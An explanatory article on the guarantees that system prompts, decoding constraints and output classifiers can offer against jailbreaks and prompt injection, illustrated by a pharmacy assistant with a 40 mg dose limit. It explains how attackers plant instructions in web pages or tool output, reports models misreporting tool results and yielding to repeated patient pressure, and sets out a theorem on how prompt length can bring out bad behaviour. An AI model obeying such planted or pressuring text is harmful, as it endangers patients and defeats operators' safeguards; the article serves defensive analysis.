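# What guarantees inference-time controls on language models can offer against adversarial inputs

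## What a guarantee says and where inference-time controls act

An inference-time control changes how a trained language model behaves while it runs, without changing its weights (the numbers that training produced). The four main types are system prompts, which are standing instructions the operator places before the user's text; activation interventions, which alter the model's internal numerical states during a run; decoding constraints, which restrict which words can come next; and output classifiers, which are separate or attached models that judge the text and can block it. These controls are attractive because retraining is hard after release, while the rules keep changing. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions evolving safety policies and differing national requirements.

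People use the word "guarantee" for both mathematical proofs and records of failed attacks when they describe how well inference-time controls withstand inputs chosen to defeat them. Telling the two apart requires some detail about how a model produces text.

### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to one. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your"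 and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end token.

Operators can make the draw more predictable by dividing the scores by a number below one, the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "all" rises to 0.95 and that of "that" falls to about 4 in 100 million. Softmax never gives a token with a finite score a probability of exactly zero, which is why, as Jurafsky and Martin note, plain sampling "could also generate any token". Training can make a bad sentence extremely improbable, but making its probability exactly zero requires another step. An operator can also remove chance by always taking the highest-scoring token. This does not help much by itself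 against an attacker, since the prompt determines which token scores highest and the attacker writes part of the prompt.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to y_L:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

In a proof, a model is a rule that assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over all possible answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) builds on this description. If F is the set of forbidden answers, the probability p(x) of failure on prompt x is the sum of P(y | x) over every y in F. Nobody can compute that sum by listing the answers, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens.

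### Where the controls act

Each control changes a different step of this process. A system prompt s changes the input, so the answer comes from P(y | s, x) instead of P(y | x). The network receives s and x as one continuous string, so instructions and data do not reach it through separate channels. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) see this lack of separation as the root of many security weaknesses in language-model applications.

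To turn text into scores, the network passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which updates the list. An activation intervention edits the list partway through, which changes the scores. A decoding constraint acts after the scores are computed and before a token is drawn. It sets the probability of every token that would break a formal rule to exactly zero, which softmax cannot do, and rescales the rest. An output classifier checks the model's text, in some systems while it is still being generated, and withholds the text if it classifies it as forbidden. This does not change the distribution of the model's own answers. Similar classifiers can screen the prompt before the model runs.

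Inference-time controls do not change the model's weights, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the controls. The survey also counts pruning, which deletes parts of the network, as inference-time control, but pruning changes the weights and so falls outside the definition used here.

### A pharmacy assistant with a dose limit

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chat assistant that must never recommend a dose above a set maximum, which for one medicine is 40 mg a day. The assistant fills in an order form with a field for the daily dose in milligrams, and it also writes advice to the customer in ordinary sentences.

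The number in the form's field must be at most 40. This is a formal property, meaning that a few lines of code can decide whether any given output satisfies it. The advice must not recommend more than 40 mg a day, which is a property of the text's meaning. "Take two 20 mg tablets in the morning and two more at night" recommends 80 mg, yet no number in it exceeds 20. Whether "Take twice what you had last week" breaks the limit depends on what the customer took last week.

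This difference does not affect the mathematics. Nazeri and colleagues define the forbidden set through an "oracle", any procedure that labels a text harmful or harmless, which can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. A proof holds with any of them, but the choice matters in the pharmacy case. A word list applies its own rule without error but misses the tablets, while a classifier or a human comes closer to the meaning but makes mistakes.

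Their definition also requires that a harmful text stay harmful whatever follows it. This requirement fits a completed form field but is less suited to prose, where "Take 80 mg a day" might continue "was the advice in the old leaflet, and it was wrong".

### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee states that a named property holds for a named set of inputs, with some probability and under some assumptions, and there must be a way to check it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal for systems with quantitative safety guarantees, similarly calls for a specification, a "world model" that describes the system's surroundings, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to that model. In the pharmacy, the world model would include the strength of a tablet and the table of maximum doses. If the table lists the wrong maximum, even a correct proof about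 the form field may not keep the dose safe.

Two of these parts need particular scrutiny. One is the property, because what is proved can differ from what is wanted. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a method for keeping a model's internal states inside a region learned from examples of safe text. The paper acknowledges that the learned classifier can label an internal state safe while later layers and the choice of tokens still produce unsafe text, and it disclaims any worst-case guarantee about the text.

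A guarantee also depends on its assumptions. SmoothLLM is a defence that runs a model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt. Its original certificate assumed that an attack string always stops working once enough of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that the string usually stops working, and derives a new bound. The defence is the same in both cases, but the guarantee an operator can truthfully claim depends on which assumption real attacks satisfy.

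### When an attacker chooses the input

The set of inputs matters most when there is an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues list the capabilities relevant to language models: sending queries, altering documents that the model will read, tampering with training data, and modifying the model itself. Inference-time controls mainly defend against the first two.

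A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as a customer's message that leads the assistant to recommend 80 mg. Prompt injection exploits the fact that untrusted text is joined to the operator's instructions. This text can come from the user. In indirect prompt injection, it comes from another source, such as a web page about the medicine in which a third party has planted an instruction, and the customer is the victim of the attack.

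Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each request, provided that it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. An attacker who knows the defence and chooses inputs in response to it is called adaptive, and Carlini and colleagues consider tests against any other kind of attacker to be of very limited use.

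A system that rarely fails on typical inputs may still fail on an input an attacker chooses. Let D be the distribution of messages that ordinary customers send. "Rarely fails on typical inputs" is a claim about the average of p(x) when x comes from D, while "never fails on any input" is a claim about the maximum of p(x) over all x. Suppose that one message in a billion leads to an overdose recommendation every time, and that no other message ever does. The average is then one in a billion and the maximum is 1. Random testing will almost certainly miss the problem because, by Carlini and colleagues' arithmetic, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a one-in-a-billion failure. An attacker who finds the message can cause the failure every time.

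The attacker chooses the prompt but does not control which tokens the software then randomly draws. The attacker can usually try again, though, which matters a good deal for output classifiers. A bound on p(x) that holds for every prompt x therefore still applies when an attacker chooses the prompt, but a bound on the average over prompts does not.

### Five kinds of guarantee

The available guarantees for language models fall into five kinds. The table shows each one as it would apply to the pharmacy assistant, where ε is a small probability.

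| Kind | Statement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Certain for every input | No message can lead to a number above 40 in the dose field | p(x) = 0 for all x |
| Bounded probability for every input | Whatever the message, the chance of a forbidden answer is at most ε | p(x) ≤ ε for all x |
| Valid within an edit budget | If a filter catches a certain message, it also catches every version with up to k added tokens | the filter blocks every x′ within k edits of x |
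| Statistical | With 99% confidence, the failure rate on messages like those in the test is at most ε | average of p(x) over D ≤ ε |
| Measured cost of attack | Testers with stated access and skill needed a stated number of hours to get an overdose recommendation | none |

Certainty for every input comes from formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, describes it as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Verifying the dose field is a much smaller task than verifying the behaviour of a frontier model, so it is reasonable to ask for certainty about properties of that sort.

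A guarantee that bounds the probability of a forbidden output is weaker than one that rules the output out, but it can still hold for every input. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) defines two versions. An atomic certificate covers a single answer y and states that P(y | x) is at most some ε_y for all prompts x. A domain certificate requires such a bound for every forbidden answer, with one common ε. For a service that handles 10 requests a second, or roughly 315 million a year, and can tolerate one failure a year, the paper puts the necessary ε at about 10⁻⁹.

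The domain certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, but a tolerance of one failure a year applies to all of them together. A million different phrasings of an overdose recommendation, each with a probability just under 10⁻⁹, could have a combined probability of nearly one in a thousand. Emde and colleagues say the total is intractable, partly because nobody can describe the forbidden set precisely, and in practice they check the certificate against a finite collection of examples.

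Edit budgets come from research on image classifiers, where the usual question was whether a small change to a picture could alter its label. The certificate in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) guarantees that a filter will still detect a harmful prompt after an attacker adds a sequence of tokens up to a fixed length. It holds for every addition within that budget, including ones nobody has thought of. But an attacker can also write a new message from scratch, which the certificate covers only if the message happens to match a prompt the filter is known to catch plus an addition within the budget.

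Statistical guarantees are the easiest to obtain because they need only independent samples and a way to label them. The classical method that Nazeri and colleagues review, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) after n trials without a failure, where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 99% confidence, 1,000 such trials give a bound of about 0.53%. A bound of 10⁻⁹ would require more than five billion.

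The paper applies the method to one fixed prompt, so only the draw of tokens is random, but an evaluator can also apply it to prompts drawn from D. Neither bound covers a prompt that an attacker picks afterwards. The paper's own contribution is a lower bound on p(x) for the chosen prompt, computed by adding up the exact probabilities of harmful answers found by a search. This bound holds with certainty. It can prove that a model is at least that dangerous on the prompt, but it cannot prove that the model is safe.

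The measured effort needed for an attack records what particular people managed with particular resources. It does not bound p(x), and a better technique can quickly make it obsolete. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of broken defences for image classifiers, argues that if an attack takes ten seconds against one defence and one second against another that is equally robust, robustness "has not increased". That seems right about the model, but it is probably too strict for an operator when the difference is between minutes and months, because real attackers run out of money and patience, and operators can close accounts. Effort figures still need to be reported with their threat models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models or attacker goals,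 and the same applies to attack times. If testers who could only send messages took forty hours to break one assistant, and testers who could also see the classifier's scores took ten hours to break another, those figures do not show which assistant is harder to break.

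## System prompts: instructions the model may not follow

The easiest safeguard to add to the pharmacy assistant is a standing instruction such as "Never recommend more than 40 mg a day." The instruction is only more text in the prompt. It shifts the probabilities, but under plain sampling, an overdose recommendation that was possible without it remains possible. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls a measure "support-preserving" if it lowers the probability of an output without making it impossible. The paper uses the term for training and decoding penalties, but it fits system prompts equally well.

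A system prompt therefore cannot guarantee anything with certainty, even the number in the order form. It might still keep the probability of an overdose recommendation below some small ε for every message. Whether it does depends on how the model responds when the customer's text conflicts with the operator's.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Chat software inserts markers that show where each message begins and who sent it. These markers are tokens like the rest of the text, and nothing outside the network forces the model to give one sender priority over another. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often treat an operator's instructions and a stranger's as equally important, and that this underlies both jailbreaks and prompt injection. To address this, they trained a model at OpenAI to prioritize system messages over user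 messages, and user messages over text from tools such as web search.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, state the rule exactly, with an extra rank for application developers between system and user. Start with the set B₀ of all possible responses and go through the senders from highest to lowest. The instructions of sender i define a set Cᵢ of acceptable responses, and

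Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In the pharmacy example, the system prompt allows only responses that recommend at most 40 mg. If a customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the response must also be in Spanish. If a customer asks for a recommendation of 80 mg, no response can satisfy both the customer and the system prompt, so the rule discards the customer's request. The rule is clear, but a trained model only approximates it.

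Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. The training improved resistance to system prompt extraction by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Explaining the ranking in a system prompt to a model without this training worked much less well. The retrained model refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that it was "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

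Several groups have since varied this training method. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason, before answering, about how the system's and user's instructions relate. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) generates training pairs by running two conflicting text-processing instructions as programs. All this training changes the weights, so it is not an inference-time control, but it determines how far a system prompt can be relied on.

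### How often models keep to the ranking

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models rank the system prompt above the user's message, using rules that a program can check. They combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". Each rule in a pair took the higher rank in turn, which gave 1,200 prompts, none of them designed as an attack. Six models followed a single rule 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the system prompt held one rule and the user's message the other, they obeyed only the system's rule in 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average. Adding that the model must always follow the system's rule helped, but the best result on the simple prompts was 63.8%, for GPT-4o.

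Newer models do much better, though unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's task over instructions planted in tool output in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Models obeyed limits on topic and tone most often, in 93.8% of cases, but obeyed a ban on all tool calls in only 53.2%. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar spread among eight models. Some favoured the system's instructions, some favoured the user's, and some were unaffected by the instruction's position.

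One model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 100% on the 1,824 scenarios with planted instructions. The scenarios are not independent, because McCauley and colleagues generated them from templates. Even if they were independent draws from the conflicts an operator will meet, the Clopper–Pearson formula would only show, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.29%. The scenarios are also fixed in advance, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would handle an adaptive attacker.

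Guo and colleagues tested adaptive attackers. They retrained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts that a program can grade, while a second model kept revising the conflicting messages to make them harder. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They then paid 127 people to try to break the original and retrained models, with a bounty for each task, usually $510, split among those who succeeded. The attackers' success rate fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task on the retrained model and 33 on the original. Only 0.4% of individual attempts on the retrained model succeeded, and repeated attempts account for much of the difference between that figure and 11.7%. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the retrained model, which they held fixed. The attacking model's success rate started low and kept climbing.

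This is good evidence that training makes attacks harder, but it does not establish a value of ε that holds for every message. There is also a theoretical argument that for many models no useful value exists.

### The argument that a long enough prompt can bring out bad behaviour

The argument comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They consider the probability P that a model assigns to whole texts when nothing precedes them, and write it as a mixture:

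P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The components could represent sources in the training data, a few careless about doses and most careful. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and a component's behaviour is the average score of the sentences it produces.

Any distribution can be split in two, so the mixture alone assumes very little. Two further conditions do the work:

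- The bad component stays bad. Its average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes before.
- The components are distinguishable. In text typical of the bad component, each further sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the logarithm of the ratio averages more than some fixed β.

Bayes' rule then gives the weight of the bad component after a prompt s:

weight = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) × P₊(s)/P₋(s))

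Some prompt of n sentences must reach at least the average log-ratio, so it multiplies the odds on the bad component by at least e^(βn). However small α is, exponential growth overtakes it, and the odds pass even after about (1/β) ln(1/α) sentences. The theorem states that for any small ε there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the expected score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.01, this comes to 5.3 sentences. Making the bad component another thousand times less likely adds only 1.4.

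Wolf and colleagues summarise the result as covering any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing, but their theorem assumes more than that. A model could give bad advice in one sentence out of a billion, at random, regardless of what came before. Every overdose recommendation would then have a nonzero probability, yet no prompt would make one more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no persistently bad component. It would give n bad sentences in a row with probability 10⁻⁹ⁿ, which for large n is too small for the model to contain a component of fixed weight that is bad every time. The result depends on whether bad behaviour, once under way, makes more of it likely.

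A protective system prompt works through the same formula, since well-behaved text shifts the odds towards P₊. For a protective prompt of m sentences drawn from the good component, and under some added conditions, Wolf and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ an attacker can still succeed with a prompt of length

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4) + (β′/β) m + (σ/β) √(m/δ) + 1

Here β′ is an upper limit on the average log-ratio per sentence of protective text, and σ measures how much the log-ratio varies. The estimates for one behaviour of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, were β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50. With δ = 0.1, ten protective sentences add about 19.5 sentences to the length of the attacker's text. In a conversation, the model's refusals also count as protective text, so a user who starts with a weak attempt may need more text in total. Sampling n answers and keeping the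 best adds only (1/β) ln n sentences.

The theorem gives a prompt length that is enough for an attack, but a shorter prompt may also work. In the Llama 2 experiment, the default protective prompt delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence. The formula therefore does not guarantee that an attacker will need any minimum effort. If its premises hold, an attack remains possible even with a longer protective prompt.

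### Whether the premises describe real models

Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a second copy of Llama 2, fine-tuned to behave badly, as a stand-in for P₋. The theory then predicted a change in behaviour at around three sentences, close to what they observed. They also found that β was about five times larger in the model with alignment training than in the one without. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out, which would partly cancel the benefit.

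Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) provide stronger support for the mixture in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They modelled Llama-3.1-8B as weighing two hypotheses, a given persona and its absence, and predicted its yes-or-no answers as examples of the persona accumulated in the prompt. Predictions on held-out data correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, and the answers changed along an S-shaped curve, as Bayes' rule implies. However, the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, n. If the log-odds grow like nʳ with r below 1, the required prompt length grows like (ln(1/α))^(1/r), which is longer than the theorem's figure but still finite. Wolf and colleagues extend their result to a case of this kind.

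There is also evidence against the picture of a model as a few stable hypotheses that it reweights neatly. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether models' predictions stay the same on average after the models generate extra data points themselves, as a Bayesian learner's must when the order of the data carries no information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed this test in some settings. This does not refute the theorem, whose components can be any distributions over text, but it makes the picture less plausible for real models.

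Training may not be able to reduce α to exactly zero. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built small models as mixtures and trained them by reinforcement learning. Training mostly changed which component was active and left the components themselves in place. In their idealised mathematics, the weight of an inferior component approaches zero without reaching it. They caution that their models may not resemble natural ones.

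Real models also accept only a limited amount of text. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) confirms on Llama-3.1-8B that the effect of longer attack prompts follows a power law, so the size of the context window matters. But the lengths estimated for Llama 2 are only a few sentences. With β at 5, the length given by the theorem would exceed a thousand sentences only if α were below about 10⁻²¹⁰⁰. An operator can limit customers to short messages, which probably stops some attacks, but no proof establishes what limit is short enough.

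Hierarchy training suggests the most interesting way around the theorem, which assumes that the attacker's text counts as evidence about which component is active. If a model gave the user's text no weight as such evidence, β would be zero for everything an attacker can write and the proof would fail. The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that hierarchy training moves models in this direction, but that GPT-5-Mini still gives the user's text some weight.

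Later theory has mostly reinforced the original conclusion. *Mission Impossible* (2024) proves from different assumptions that jailbreaks are unavoidable unless the model's distribution is concentrated in an extremely safe region. *Blink of an eye* (2025) places the failure at the point where the text so far is much more probable under an unaligned component than under the aligned one, which is the mechanism in Wolf and colleagues' formula. All these results depend on conditions that nobody has verified for a deployed model. The case against relying on a system prompt is still strong, because the operator would need a proof that the conditions fail, and no such proof exists.

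### What the pharmacy gets from its system prompt

The pharmacy does not need to rely on an instruction for the dose field, because a decoding constraint can enforce the limit. For the written advice, the instruction should work with most customers but fail with some who keep pressing. *MedPRESS* (2026) tested models in five-turn conversations in which a patient presses the model to agree to something unsafe. Giving the model a persona provided little protection. An explicit instruction not to give in helped some models more than others, and strong models still failed under repeated pressure.

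Text from third parties is a greater concern. When planted text told models to misreport what a tool had returned, the models in IH-Benchmark resisted in only 45.4% of cases. A tampered web page about the medicine could similarly lead a model to misreport the maximum dose. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised the average rate at which models resisted planted instructions from 63.4% to 76.2%, but designs that keep untrusted text away from the decision are a sounder defense.

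System prompt instructions still help, and they take only a few lines of text. Across 99 scenarios, instructions to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), from the model's maker, gives a safety score on 500 expert-written adversarial prompts of 55.4 out of 100 without the standard system message and 67.0 with it. With a safety policy in its system prompt, the retrained GPT-5-Mini gave unsafe answers in 0.7% of difficult conversations, compared with 6.6% for the original model, and remained about as helpful.

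Adding text to a system prompt does not always help. When Guo and colleagues added reminders of the ranking and other simple safeguards to the retrained model, small gains in robustness came with larger losses in ability, and some additions made both worse. An operator should therefore test a system prompt on the model that will use it, with both ordinary and hostile requests, and repeat the test when the model changes.

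## Decoding constraints: certainty about the form of an output

At each step, constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break a rule and samples from the rest, so unlike a system prompt, it can make an output impossible. Most operators use it because other software has to read the model's output, and one missing bracket can stop that software from working. But a short proof shows that the rule also holds when someone is trying to get the model to break it.

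### From a written rule to a set of allowed tokens

The operator writes the rule in a formal notation. A regular expression describes a pattern of characters, such as "one or more digits". A grammar can also describe nesting, such as brackets inside brackets. A JSON schema lists the fields of a document in JSON, a common data format, and the values each field may hold.

Software compiles a regular expression into a finite automaton, a set of states with a table showing which state each character leads to. Some states are accepting, meaning that the text so far is complete and obeys the rule. A grammar also needs a stack, a memory of which brackets are still open. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, showed how to connect an automaton to a language model efficiently. Before the model runs, their software lists the tokens the automaton can read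 from each state. At each step of the run, a single lookup replaces a check of the whole vocabulary, which had 50,257 tokens in their comparison.

Suppose the pharmacy's dose field may hold only 10, 20 or 40, and the vocabulary consists of "0", "4", "10", "20", "40", "80" and the end token. The automaton needs three states:

- At the start, the allowed tokens are "4", "10", "20" and "40".
- After "4", the only allowed token is "0".
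- After 10, 20 or 40, the only allowed token is the end token.

A customer has persuaded the model to enter 80 mg. The model gives "80" a probability of 0.95, "40" 0.03, "20" 0.01, "4" 0.006 and "10" 0.004. The mask sets the probability of "80" to zero. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.05, and dividing by that total gives 0.6 for "40", 0.2 for "20", 0.12 for "4" and 0.08 for "10". Since "0" must follow "4", the form will show 40 with probability 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72. The model cannot write 400 either, because only the end token may follow 40.

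Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the general step as a formula. If A is the set of allowed tokens after the text so far, then

P_C(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) = P(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) / Z_t if y_t is in A, and 0 otherwise,

where Z_t is the total probability the model gave to the tokens in A. In practice, as *GRID* (2026) describes, the software sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into exactly zero.

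### Why the rule holds for every prompt

Let R be the set of texts that obey the rule. The mask allows a token only if the text, with that token added, is still the beginning of some text in R. It allows the end token only if the text is already in R. The proof is by induction on the number of tokens:

- The empty text is the beginning of every text, so it is the beginning of a text in R, provided R is not empty.
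- If the text so far is the beginning of a text in R, the next token comes from the allowed set, so the longer text is also the beginning of a text in R.
- The software can draw the end token only when the text is in R, so every completed output obeys the rule.

The prompt can change the probabilities of the allowed tokens, but it cannot add a token to the allowed set, because the software computes that set from the rule and the output so far. If the forbidden set F consists of the texts that break the rule, then p(x) = 0 for every x. The proof also does not depend on how the model was trained, so it holds against jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) extends the guarantee to diffusion models, which do not have to generate text from left to right.

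### What the proof assumes

The automaton has to match the written rule. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. The paper calls an engine under-constrained if it allows an output that the schema forbids. XGrammar, a widely used engine, did so at least once in 38 categories, compared with 8 for Outlines, 7 for llama.cpp and 1 for Guidance. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only 3 categories, while the others failed in 25 to 42. For security, failing to compile is better than being under-constrained, because the operator finds out that the rule is not being enforced.

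The same study ran the engines on thousands of real schemas. In the table, "accepted" is the share of schemas an engine did not reject, and "complied" is the share of accepted schemas for which the output was valid.

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: complied | Large GitHub schemas: accepted | Large GitHub schemas: complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
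| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| OpenAI's service | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

Not all of these failures were cases where an engine allowed invalid output. Outlines did badly mainly because it exceeded a 40-second time limit. OpenAI's service ran a different model from the rest, and OpenAI seems to have chosen to support only what it could enforce. The engines have also had nearly two years to improve. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found that Outlines and XGrammar both brought five small models to 100% validity on 14 simpler tasks. Without constraints, the models' validity ranged from 78.6% to 100%.

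An operator should still check which parts of a schema a service enforces. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Structured outputs*, promises compliance through constrained decoding, but the service supports only a subset of JSON Schema, and some of Anthropic's software libraries transform the schema before sending it. The operator must also keep control of the constraints, because the caller supplies them with each request, and constraints set by an attacker can weaken a model's safeguards.

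The mask must also translate correctly between characters and tokens. *GRID* points out that several tokens can share one spelling, so a mask that blocks one token for "80" has to block every other token spelled the same way. A less serious problem is that the model can split a valid text into unusual tokens. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that spells "racecar" as "r", "a", "ce", "car", although its training data always split the word into "race" and "car". The output obeys the rule, but its token sequence is unlike those the model learned from.

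Constrained decoding reaches a dead end when there is no allowed token left to draw. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that the simple method, which avoids only tokens that cause an immediate error, assumes this never happens. Checking that a valid ending exists removes most dead ends, but the vocabulary must contain the tokens needed to spell that ending. A sampling setting that discards improbable tokens before the mask is applied can also cause a dead end. As long as the software reports an error, a dead end stops generation without letting a forbidden output through.

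Finally, the proof covers only outputs that reach the end token. Anthropic warns that a response may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or runs out of tokens. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 115 meeting transcripts, with provider-enforced schemas and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Only 81% to 96% of the outputs were valid. The paper does not explain the failures, though truncation may account for some.

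The pharmacy can guard against most of these problems with a few lines of separate code that check the finished form and reject any dose above 40. For a property this simple, the check alone gives as much certainty about what reaches the order system as constrained decoding does. But constrained decoding also produces a usable form on nearly every request, while a check alone might reject one form after another.

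### What the pharmacy's form can rule out

With the list in place, no message can put a number above 40 in the dose field, but a customer may still obtain any number on the list, because the prompt shifts the probabilities of the allowed values and the customer can try again. The pharmacy should therefore assume that anyone can get 40 mg, including a patient for whom 10 mg is the right dose. It can narrow the list for each patient before the model runs, using records that the customer cannot edit, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of those records.

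Limits on separate fields may still allow too high a daily dose. Suppose the form asks for the strength of a tablet (10 or 20 mg), the number of tablets per dose (1 or 2) and the number of doses per day (1, 2 or 3). Each value looks harmless, yet together they can come to 120 mg a day. If the daily limit is 40 mg, an automaton can allow exactly the 8 of the 12 combinations that stay within it. It cannot stop a customer from placing two orders on the same day, because it starts afresh with each output, so the software around the model has to add up the orders.

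A free-text field leaves a bigger gap. If the notes field accepts any characters, the model can put 40 in the dose field and "repeat this dose in the evening" in the notes, and the form still obeys the schema. Pharmacies already have this problem with human prescribers. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* found that the most common electronic prescribing errors requiring a pharmacist's intervention came from the instructions field. *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* reported that most directions were sent in a 140-character free-text field, although the technical standard also offered a structured one.

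The pharmacy could leave free text out of the form and have ordinary software write the directions from the checked fields. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system at Amazon Pharmacy. A language model extracts the core parts of a direction, such as dose and frequency, and the system assembles them into a complete direction. The system is meant to reduce ordinary errors, but if the extracted parts were constrained, the design would also limit what an attacker could get into the directions.

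### Rules about words and rules about meaning

The guarantee extends to any rule for which software can decide whether an unfinished text still has a continuation that obeys it. Such rules include number formats, lists of options and the syntax of programming languages. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes the language that a constraint enforces from the language actually wanted. The proof covers only the enforced language. The two languages are similar for the dose field but very different for written advice.

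A mask can guarantee that the text never contains "80 mg". But like any list of banned words, this rule misses an overdose stated as a number of tablets, and it also stops the model from writing "never take 80 mg". Nguyen and colleagues suggest using constrained decoding to filter prohibited content, but they tried it only in a preliminary experiment.

Masking can even make an unlisted phrasing more likely. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a complete permitted answer y of L tokens:

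P_C(y | x) = P(y | x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_L)

Z is never greater than 1, so masking never lowers the probability of a permitted answer. Nguyen and colleagues prove this to show that constraints do not hurt accuracy when the rule permits the correct answer. Masking also never lowers the probability of an overdose recommendation that the word list fails to catch.

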